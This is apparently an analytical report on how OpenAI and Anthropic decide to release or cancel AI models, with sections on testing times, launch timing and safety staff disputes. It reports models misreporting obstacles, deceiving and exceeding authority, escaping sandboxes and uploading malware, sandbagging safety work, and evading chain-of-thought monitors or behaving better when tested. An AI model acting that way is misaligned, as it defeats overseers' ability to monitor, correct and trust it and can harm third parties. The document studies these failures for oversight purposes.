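In its announcement of GPT-6.2 Astra and the companion model GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI reported that the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI added instructions in Codex that substantially reduced these omissions and released the models.

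According to system card extracts in Mowshowitz's review, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some cases was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had therefore shipped two successive models that were each harder to monitor, in some respects, than the one before.

Leaving out an obstacle is similar to what GPT-6.1 Astra did, but milder. A user who reads that a report is ready, and doesn't learn that one of its sources was missing, has an inaccurate picture of the work. OpenAI's response suggests that it has no fixed rule against releasing models with this kind of fault, and that it considers how much of it there is and whether there is an easy fix. The instructions don't help customers who use the model without them.

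It isn't clear whether OpenAI built GPT-6.2 Astra by retraining the cancelled model, GPT-6.1 Astra. If it did, the cancellation amounted to a delay of a month or two, much like Anthropic's handling of Claude Opus 4. If it started from something else, OpenAI gave up more by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Anthropic's Mythos 5

Mythos 5, made by OpenAI's main rival Anthropic, is a useful comparison. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported figures from Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where a model could easily reach credentials or files it wasn't supposed to use.

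| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The weak sandbox makes such behaviour far more likely than it would be in ordinary use. Yet Mythos 5 had also misbehaved outside Anthropic's own tests. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three escapes by models including Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.7. An outside evaluator had misconfigured the network protection, and the models reached real systems on the internet. In one case a model uploaded malware to a public code library. Two affected companies didn't notice until Anthropic told them.

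Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work, froze the setup of some training environments and paused non-essential training, according to the same report. The escapes didn't affect its public products. So Anthropic, like OpenAI, responded mainly by changing how it trained and tested models.

Anthropic seems simply to have replaced Mythos 5. It released Mythos 5.1 and then, in November, Mythos 5.2, and no announcement that it withdrew Mythos 5 over its behaviour has come to light. Anthropic had already restricted who could use its Mythos models, but Semafor links that restriction to their capabilities. Anthropic may have measured the 39% only while preparing a successor, in which case it wouldn't have had that figure when it decided to release Mythos 5.

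If the figures reflect real improvement, replacing the model reduced this behaviour about 13-fold, and Anthropic didn't have to give anything up. But Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested, so part of the drop may be because it behaves better only in tests.

### What set the cancelled model apart

OpenAI's three Astra models are the closest thing to a controlled comparison, and one pattern fits all three of its decisions.

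| Model | Alignment compared with the model before it | Main concern | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Better in most tests | Harder to monitor | Released with more monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse in two important respects | Deception, exceeding its authority | Cancelled |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | About the same in most tests | Unreported obstacles, evaluation awareness | Released, with instructions in Codex |

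OpenAI released the two models that behaved at least about as well as what customers already had, and cancelled the third, which behaved worse. Jain spoke of a fixed bar, but OpenAI could also have a rule against releasing a model that behaves worse than those already on sale. Three models are too few for outsiders to tell whether it uses one standard or both. The difference would matter if OpenAI ever had a bad model on sale, because a successor could then be no worse and still be dangerous. OpenAI also seems to compare how models behave much more than how easily people can check that behavior, since lower monitorability didn't stop either release.

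Severity is harder to judge because OpenAI doesn't appear to have published failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders can't say how much worse it was. Severity alone also wouldn't explain why Sol stayed on sale after taking part in a real break-in, unless OpenAI judges a model together with its safeguards. It probably does, which is fair as long as the safeguards work. They might have worked less well on GPT-6.1 Astra, because a monitor can't easily tell whether a user would have agreed to an extra step.

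Visibility to customers fits the record better. GPT-6.1 Astra would have taken unwanted actions in customers' accounts and misreported them, and some customers would have found out. Very few customers would notice that a model's reasoning had become less informative, or that it did poor work on OpenAI's safety research. This is consistent with the commercial argument, including its weakness on faults customers cannot see. GPT-6.2 Astra is a partial exception because customers could discover that it had omitted an obstacle, but OpenAI could reduce that fault with a few lines of text.

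Every decision was also easier because another model was available. GPT-6 Astra could stand in for GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI had other research models when it shut off access to the one responsible for most of the break-in. The record has no case in which OpenAI gave up its best product with nothing comparable to sell.

OpenAI was also in a strong competitive position when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. According to The Next Web, the company had just claimed to have overtaken every rival. A company that believes it is ahead can skip an upgrade with less risk. By the time OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic had brought out Fable 5.2, and skipping a second upgrade would have been riskier. That fits the view that competition makes developers less willing to hold models back, but GPT-6.2 Astra also did better in tests than the cancelled model had, which is enough to explain its release even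 without pressure from Anthropic.

Public scrutiny was at its height in the last week of September. OpenAI had disclosed the incidents on government websites and paused its training on the Friday, and the cancellation became public on the Monday. If, only days later, OpenAI had released a model known to exceed its authority, reporters at the developer conference would have asked why. Scrutiny can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only eight days after publishing its full account of the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI had a good answer to critics of that release, which was that the new model behaved better than the old one.

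OpenAI also explained the cancellation publicly when Jain gave the Wall Street Journal an interview about the model's faults. Few outsiders would have noticed if the company had quietly dropped the unreleased upgrade. Zeff called the cancellation a rare case. Other developers may have abandoned models for similar reasons without disclosing it, so known cancellations may understate how often this happens.

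## Whether release dates and testing times follow rivals

A developer can cancel a faulty model only if it finds the fault before launch. If it sets its launch date in response to rivals' launches, testers may have less time to find faults. A fault found late is also harder to act on, because a delay leaves customers comparing the rival's new model with the developer's old one.

The effect of shortening a test depends on how long it was to begin with. If each day of testing has a 10% chance of exposing a certain fault, cutting testing from six months to one month lowers the chance of finding it from nearly 100% to 96%, but cutting it further to a week lowers the chance to 52%. This assumes that the tests can expose the fault at all. None of OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update of April 2025 measured sycophancy, so more weeks of the same tests would probably have missed it too.

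### Testing times

The best-documented case of shortened testing came before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. According to a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal reprinted, OpenAI's leaders set the launch date, and testers compressed their evaluations of catastrophic risks into one week despite complaints from staff. The company invited employees to a launch party before the testing had begun. "We basically failed at the process," one of the newspaper's anonymous sources said. A member of the testing team said a week had been enough to complete the tests but admitted the timing had been "squeezed". OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time in future.

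In April, the team and the company's leaders had agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier iteration of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. OpenAI could therefore reject the newest version without missing its launch date. That date seems to have been chosen with Google in mind, since OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before Google opened its annual developer conference, which Google had announced well in advance.

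In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. According to City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, GPT-4 had six months of testing, while testers of newer models sometimes had less than a week. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that testers had only days for the o3 model, and that sources attributed the rush to competition from Meta, Google and xAI.

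This is the most direct testimony that competition led OpenAI to shorten its testing, although it comes from unnamed people. The comparison with GPT-4 probably overstates how much less thorough the testing became. OpenAI began testing GPT-4 before it had launched ChatGPT, when its staff were still working out how to test such a model. By 2025 they had many ready-made automated tests that could run overnight.

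The little that OpenAI has published about 2026 suggests longer testing periods. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in its safeguards before a limited preview on 26 June. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), it released the model to developers generally on 9 July, after 13 days of restricted use. Safety work on GPT-6 Astra then delayed that model by some weeks.

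| Model | Reported testing time | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | Financial Times |
| GPT-4o (2024) | One week for catastrophic risks | Staff and a company representative |
| o3 (2025) | Days | Unnamed testers |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | "Multiple weeks" of attacks on its safeguards | OpenAI |

These periods cover different kinds of testing, so comparing them doesn't show that OpenAI has reversed the earlier cuts. The 2026 account also comes from the company, while the worst of the earlier accounts came from unhappy insiders. None of the four figures separates out the time testers spent looking for deception or actions beyond the model's authority, which would matter most for a misbehaving model.

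### Late and missing system cards

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) is dated 8 August, nearly three months after the model's launch. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published a model card, its equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. A Google executive said that the first release was experimental and that the company had already tested the model for safety. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and published no system card for it, because the company did not consider it a frontier model.

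OpenAI's reason makes some sense for dangerous capabilities, since a weaker model can usually do less harm than the strongest one already on sale, but it makes less sense for misbehaviour. Two outside teams soon found evidence that GPT-4.1 misbehaved more readily than GPT-4o in some conditions. One team, led by Owain Evans, found this after training the models further on insecure code.

A late system card delays outsiders' chance to object, even when testers finish their work before launch, as they did for GPT-4o. Businesses had nearly three months to build products on GPT-4o before OpenAI published its card, so withdrawing the model had become more expensive.

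### The code red

The strongest evidence that a rival moved a release date comes from December 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 in November, and it beat OpenAI's best model on several measures. On 1 December, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising and AI agents. He also promised a new reasoning model for the following week, according to Fortune (2025).

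OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. The Verge had reported that OpenAI originally planned the release for later in December, but that "pressure from competitors has moved the release forward" (extract reproduced in *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*). If that is right, competition brought the release forward by at most 20 days.

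According to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025), OpenAI's executives denied that GPT-5.2 was a reply to Gemini 3 and said the company had worked on it for many months. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but was not the reason it came out that week. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that some customers had been testing the model for several weeks, so OpenAI must have had a working version before the code red memo.

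The two accounts can both be true, because a company can spend many months on a model and still bring its launch forward by two weeks. Altman had already promised a model for the following week in his memo, so OpenAI may well have decided on the timing before the code red, during the two weeks when its staff were taking in Google's results.

Some employees reportedly asked OpenAI to postpone GPT-5.2 so that they could improve it, according to the TechCrunch article *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*. They may have wanted better performance rather than more safety testing. Simo said that OpenAI releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols, and that GPT-5.2 had improved on nearly every dimension of safety. So the episode is good evidence that competition can change a release date, but there is no known fault in GPT-5.2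 that OpenAI would have caught with more time.

OpenAI has declared more than one code red. Its research chief, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company used them whenever it wanted everyone to concentrate on one goal.

### September and November 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later. Google and Meta also released models that week, and The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026) reported that all four companies' launches fell within 72 hours.

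OpenAI clearly had Anthropic in mind. Willison (2026) called Astra "clearly OpenAI's Fable competitor" and noted that the two models cost the same. But Anthropic had already charged that price for Fable 5, so OpenAI could have matched it without knowing when Fable 5.1 would appear. OpenAI had also delayed Astra for safety work. Without that delay, Astra would presumably have come out well before Fable 5.1, and the timing would not have drawn comment.

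The November releases came in the middle of a price war. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November at 20% below Astra's price, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra soon afterwards. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI、Claude新旗舰同日曝光* (2026), had already described OpenAI quietly trying out GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex by 2 November. One user's bill attributed about a fifth of their usage to it. (The report also expected Anthropic's next models to carry the number 5.5, so its leaks need some caution.)

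If the leak about OpenAI was right, Fable 5.2 can't have prompted OpenAI to build GPT-6.2 Astra, though it could have affected the announcement date. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had taken first place only days before the leak, could have affected the date too. OpenAI had a successor in live use about five weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, which suggests the cancellation didn't delay OpenAI much.

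### How many close pairs chance would produce

Companies that release models often will sometimes release them together by accident. Imagine two developers that each release ten models a year on random days. The three days on either side of a given launch, plus the day itself, make a window of seven days. The chance that at least one of the other company's launches falls inside it is

1 − (1 − 7/365)¹⁰ ≈ 18%

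Over the year, the expected number of close pairs is 10 × 10 × 7/365, or about 1.9.

The same calculation can be repeated with real dates from the two companies' records. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list eight launches of new models from January to July 2026, if models launched on the same day count as one launch. OpenAI's changelog lists seven for the same months, if audio and image models and entries labelled as updates are excluded.

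| Period in 2026 | Anthropic launches | OpenAI launches | Close pairs expected by chance | Close pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–July | 8 | 7 | 1.8 | 0 or 1 |
| September–mid-November | 5 | 4 | 1.8 | At least 2 |

The first row has no close pairs if a launch counts from the day a model became available to outside developers. Dating GPT-5.3-Codex from 5 February instead gives one pair, because OpenAI opened it to users of its coding tool that day and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6 the same day. Either way, the companies' launches coincided no more often than random launches would.

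The autumn row includes the September pair as well as GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which came out in the same week as Claude Opus 5.5. There could be two more pairs, depending on when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. According to posts on OpenAI's developer forum, GPT-6.1 Sol was out by 9 October. Even if both pairs count, four or more would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

If the window is wide enough, a company's launches can seem to respond to a rival's just by chance. Three of OpenAI's seven launches from January to July came seven to nine days after one by Anthropic. The ten days after each Anthropic launch cover more than a third of that period, so we would expect two or three of OpenAI's launches to fall there by chance.

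The count is equally poor evidence that the companies were not racing. Chance would be an unlikely explanation only if there were at least five close pairs between January and July, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. If OpenAI had deliberately timed two of its seven launches to match Anthropic's and left the others to chance, the total would reach five only about 15% of the time.

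Launches by four developers within 72 hours are more striking. If four particular companies each launched ten models a year at random times, all four would launch within 72 hours of each other about once in 45 years. At 15 launches each, which is close to Anthropic's rate in 2026, this would happen about once in nine years. However, a cluster involving xAI or a Chinese developer would have attracted the same attention. Six developers can form 15 different groups of four, so if each made 15 launches a year, chance would produce more than one such cluster a year.

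### What else sets the dates

Several causes can bring launches close together without either company reacting to the other. One is conferences, such as the one OpenAI holds in the autumn. Another is computing capacity. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips at a site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A company can't begin a run of that size until it has the chips, so rivals that receive the same generation of chips at about the same time may also have their models ready at about the same time.

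Government decisions can also bring rivals' release dates close together. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, then had to withdraw them in a dispute with the US government over foreign nationals' access. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 later that month, but its wider release also depended on government approval, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, and OpenAI's general release followed eight days later. Officials' decisions could explain that timing even if the companies weren't racing each other.

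Internal launch plans would distinguish these causes much better than public dates can. A response to a rival would change the plan soon after the rival's launch or a leak about it. A launch timed to a conference would be in the plan months ahead, and a chip shortage would delay the training run before anyone had a model to test. The Verge's report on GPT-5.2 is more informative than a year of release dates because it includes an earlier plan to compare with the actual launch.

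To find out whether rushing also leads companies to keep faulty models, researchers would need to know the date staff discovered each serious fault and what the company then did. If developers repaired most faults found a month before launch but shipped equally serious ones found in the last three days, that would be strong evidence that deadlines weaken their willingness to act. If this happened mainly when a company had moved a launch earlier in response to a rival, competition would be the likely cause. The records would have to begin when staff first used the model internally, since a developer can have a capable model long before its rivals see it.

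## Disputes between safety staff and company leaders

Testers who find a serious fault just before launch rarely have the power to decide whether to delay the launch because of it.

### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group only advises on releases. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the group can't "filibuster", because the leaders may decide without it. The leaders also appoint the group's members for one-year terms, so they could decline to reappoint someone who objected too often.

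The board's Safety and Security Committee can overrule the chief executive. Peters reported for The Verge in 2024 that the committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But company leaders brief the committee on the test results, so it may hear about a dispute with safety staff only from the leaders who overruled them. Employees can ask for a summary of the results and the group's recommendation, and can report suspected breaches of the framework.

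The process is also poorly suited to judging misbehaviour. OpenAI wrote it for severe harm from biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. The group reviews every frontier release, so it would still review a model that lied to customers about their work, but it would have no threshold for judging the lying. Under the process, deception matters mainly when a model is already dangerously capable, because OpenAI can then cite a lack of deception as one reason to think the model is safe.

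OpenAI has since added a check for misbehaviour. GPT-6 Astra had to pass what OpenAI calls a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before staff could use it internally, though the company didn't say who could override a failed result. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

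Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer formally has a stronger position than OpenAI's advisers, because the officer and the chief executive decide together. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety frameworks left approval to the company's own governance bodies. An ordinary safety researcher at any of the three companies has no veto and can only persuade, complain or leave.

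### Why safety staff resigned

Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment, left in May 2024 and complained that safety had come second to products (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He had jointly led the Superalignment team, to which OpenAI had pledged 20% of its computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. According to The Next Web, OpenAI broke up two more safety teams, one in October 2024 and one in February 2026. Other senior staff left in the summer of 2026, including the head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

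This is decent evidence that safety staff at OpenAI often lost arguments about priorities, but much weaker evidence about whether the company would retire a bad model. By September OpenAI had a different head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who was explaining in public why it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A company can neglect long-term safety research and still refuse to ship a particular model, because far more customers would notice the model's faults than the missing research. But a company with fewer safety researchers will probably find fewer faults.

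Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 got far more attention than Leike's. Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI, said the two companies were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly (PBS, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). Coxon's post was viewed more than 100 million times within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's, according to Fortune (2026). In Fortune's assessment, the political mood had changed more than the argument had.

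Coxon left two months before receiving any equity, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and so had "nothing to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Coxon's sincerity is hard to doubt, given the money lost by leaving. But the complaint was about the race between AI developers and where it might lead, and Coxon isn't known to have named a model that Anthropic should have withdrawn.

Anthropic's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, shared some of these fears and admitted that the company had no clear way to align self-improving superintelligent systems, according to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk. Someone with both views has good reason to want a slowdown but no particular reason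 to want current models withdrawn.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary. Both could be right. OpenAI had just paused its most advanced training for 11 days, but a company with a bad safety culture might well do that after a frightening incident.

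On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, urged people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. By staying, they help those companies build more dangerous models and make them look more responsible. But if the most worried people leave, those who review the next model will be less worried on average, and leaders will meet less resistance to releasing it. Staff inside the company raised the concerns that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, which outsiders could not have done because they had never seen the model.

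A credible threat to leave may achieve more than either leaving or staying quietly. Competition makes the threat more credible, since a rival will hire a good researcher who resigns. A developer that keeps a misbehaving model against its researchers' advice could therefore lose some of them, which the earlier decision rule did not take into account. The threat is weaker if every rival is just as careless, which was roughly Coxon's view of the two leading companies.

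### The argument over GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

Just before Astra's launch, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, a technique in which a model processes the same text several times before it writes anything. Reasoning done this way doesn't appear in the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI relied on heavily to catch misbehaviour. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, said it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". He most feared that later models would do nearly all their reasoning outside the chain of thought. Fortune (2026) reported that other safety experts feared rivals would copy the technique and take it further.

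Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied about four hours after the story broke. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, which collects the exchanges, quotes him as saying that Astra's depth of computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the report very bad if true, called the correction great news. Pachocki worried that the confusion could start a race if other developers gave up readable reasoning because they thought OpenAI already had. Larsen's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo replied that developers already seemed to be in "something of a race to the bottom" on monitorability.

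Astra was nevertheless much harder to monitor than its predecessors. OpenAI had tested how often its models could control what they wrote in their chains of thought when told to. On chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the rates were:

| Model | Controlled its written reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

OpenAI attributed the decline mostly to Astra's greater intelligence. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* disputes this because the decline was larger than earlier trends would suggest. The disagreement matters for competition because developers could agree to avoid a design choice if it caused the decline. If intelligence caused it, every developer's models will become harder to check as they improve, and an agreement about architecture won't help much.

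Several OpenAI employees expressed concern about this publicly. Tomek Korbak was "deeply worried" and saw no good substitute for reading chains of thought, but said monitoring still worked reliably when monitors also had access to the model's actions. Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that improves itself, wanted developers to agree on shared limits. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Carroll as arguing that nobody wants very capable models that can cause severe harm undetected, so a common limit should suit everyone. That may be too hopeful, because a developer can want an industry-wide limit and still gain by being the one that exceeds it.

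Safety researchers also disagreed among themselves. Joshua Achiam, who had led one of OpenAI's disbanded safety teams, thought written reasoning was too fragile to be worth coordinating around. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a useful tool's eventual failure is no reason to break it early. Leaders who reject one group's advice may therefore do so because they find another group more convincing.

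None of the employees quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* asked OpenAI to hold Astra back. They were mostly worried about the trend. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, had a more specific concern. Transformer's article on the launch reported that he was very worried Astra was deliberately doing badly on safety work it disliked. An experiment on safety research that OpenAI published two months later largely supported his concern.

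Greenblatt also suspected that OpenAI had patched individual problems in Astra without changing the tendency behind them, because some specific kinds of misbehaviour had fallen from a high rate in GPT-5.6 Sol to almost zero in Astra. A model that had really improved would also score near zero on those tests, so a different test is needed to distinguish the two explanations. The UK's AI Security Institute ran one, a simulation based on the summer's break-ins. Astra wrote malicious code for an open-source project outside its task and invented identities to get the code accepted, in some cases after explicit instructions not to use the internet. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, so it might have behaved better in a real one, but the result still favours Greenblatt's explanation.

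### A limit with no number or deadline

At the launch event, Pachocki promised that OpenAI would not let its ability to monitor alignment fall below a certain level. "We will withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence," he said. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, published three days after the launch, Pachocki (2026) repeated that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling "as needed". He also thought that no developer could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

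OpenAI gave no number for this level, no test to measure it and no date for setting it. The second of three loss-of-control tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* comes closest. It describes a model that can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and gives no percentages.

The figures in the table show why a numerical limit would matter. If OpenAI had set a limit on that measure after testing Sol, Astra would have exceeded a limit of 50% but not one of 75%. If the leaders choose the limit only after seeing the results, they can always set it just above the latest model's score.

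There are reasons to be cautious about a fixed number. A developer might train its models to score well on the chosen test without making them any easier to monitor, and Carroll himself called agreeing on acceptable levels a non-trivial problem. OpenAI also said in Astra's system card that it could accept a further decline if it found new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. That is sensible, since monitoring is only a way to find out whether a model is safe, but the same leaders would decide whether the new evidence was good enough.

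Even if the promise were precise, it would not cover retirement. Pachocki spoke of withholding scaling, which means not training larger models, so OpenAI could reach its limit, keep the promise and still sell Astra. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra, which evaded monitors better than Astra in some tests, without announcing that it had reached a limit.

Progress toward shared limits has been slow. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman offered a starting point for common safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. A 2025 paper co-written by Pachocki urged developers to measure and report monitorability, and under the EU's code of practice such reports go to the European AI Office, according to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). A regulator that receives these reports could at least see if monitorability declined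 across several companies.

### How far to trust the testimony

Only complaints about a model's behaviour are directly relevant to a developer's willingness to retire a model, and most of the public complaints are about other things.

| Who complained | Main subject | What happened to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Leike, 2024 | Priorities and culture | No particular model |
| Coxon, 2026 | The race between companies | No particular model |
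| Robinson, 2026 | Culture | No particular model |
| Korbak and Carroll, 2026 | How well people can monitor Astra and its successors | Stayed on sale |
| GPT-4o's expert testers, 2025 | Behaviour | Released, then rolled back |
| Williams, 2026 | Behaviour | Stayed on sale |
| Researchers testing GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Behaviour | Cancelled |

In the last three rows, staff concerns kept a model off the market only once, when the model was unreleased and customers already had a good alternative. All three cases come from OpenAI, whose staff speak unusually freely, so these cases may not be typical of other companies.

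The public record probably makes safety staff look less successful than they are, because people who lose disputes are more likely to resign and talk. Suppose, for illustration, that safety staff object to 20 releases, win 12 of the disputes and lose 8, and that outsiders hear about half of the losses but only one in six of the wins. Outsiders would then know of 4 losses and 2 wins, and would conclude that safety staff lose two thirds of the time when they actually lose 40%.

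Employees waiting for shares have a reason to keep quiet about disputes they lose, and few would give up as much as Coxon did. Staff don't press some objections because they expect to lose. Companies also choose which of their decisions to explain, and they prefer those that make them look careful. OpenAI's report that Astra had quietly done worse work on safety research deserves more trust than the company's praise for Astra's alignment, because the report was embarrassing.

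The argument over Astra avoids part of this problem, since most of the OpenAI critics still worked there. But they could discuss only what the company allowed them to make public, and their posts don't reveal what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. Under its framework, OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning. It could publish how often its leaders have rejected the group's advice, and how many of those cases concerned a model's behaviour, without disclosing anything about how the models work.
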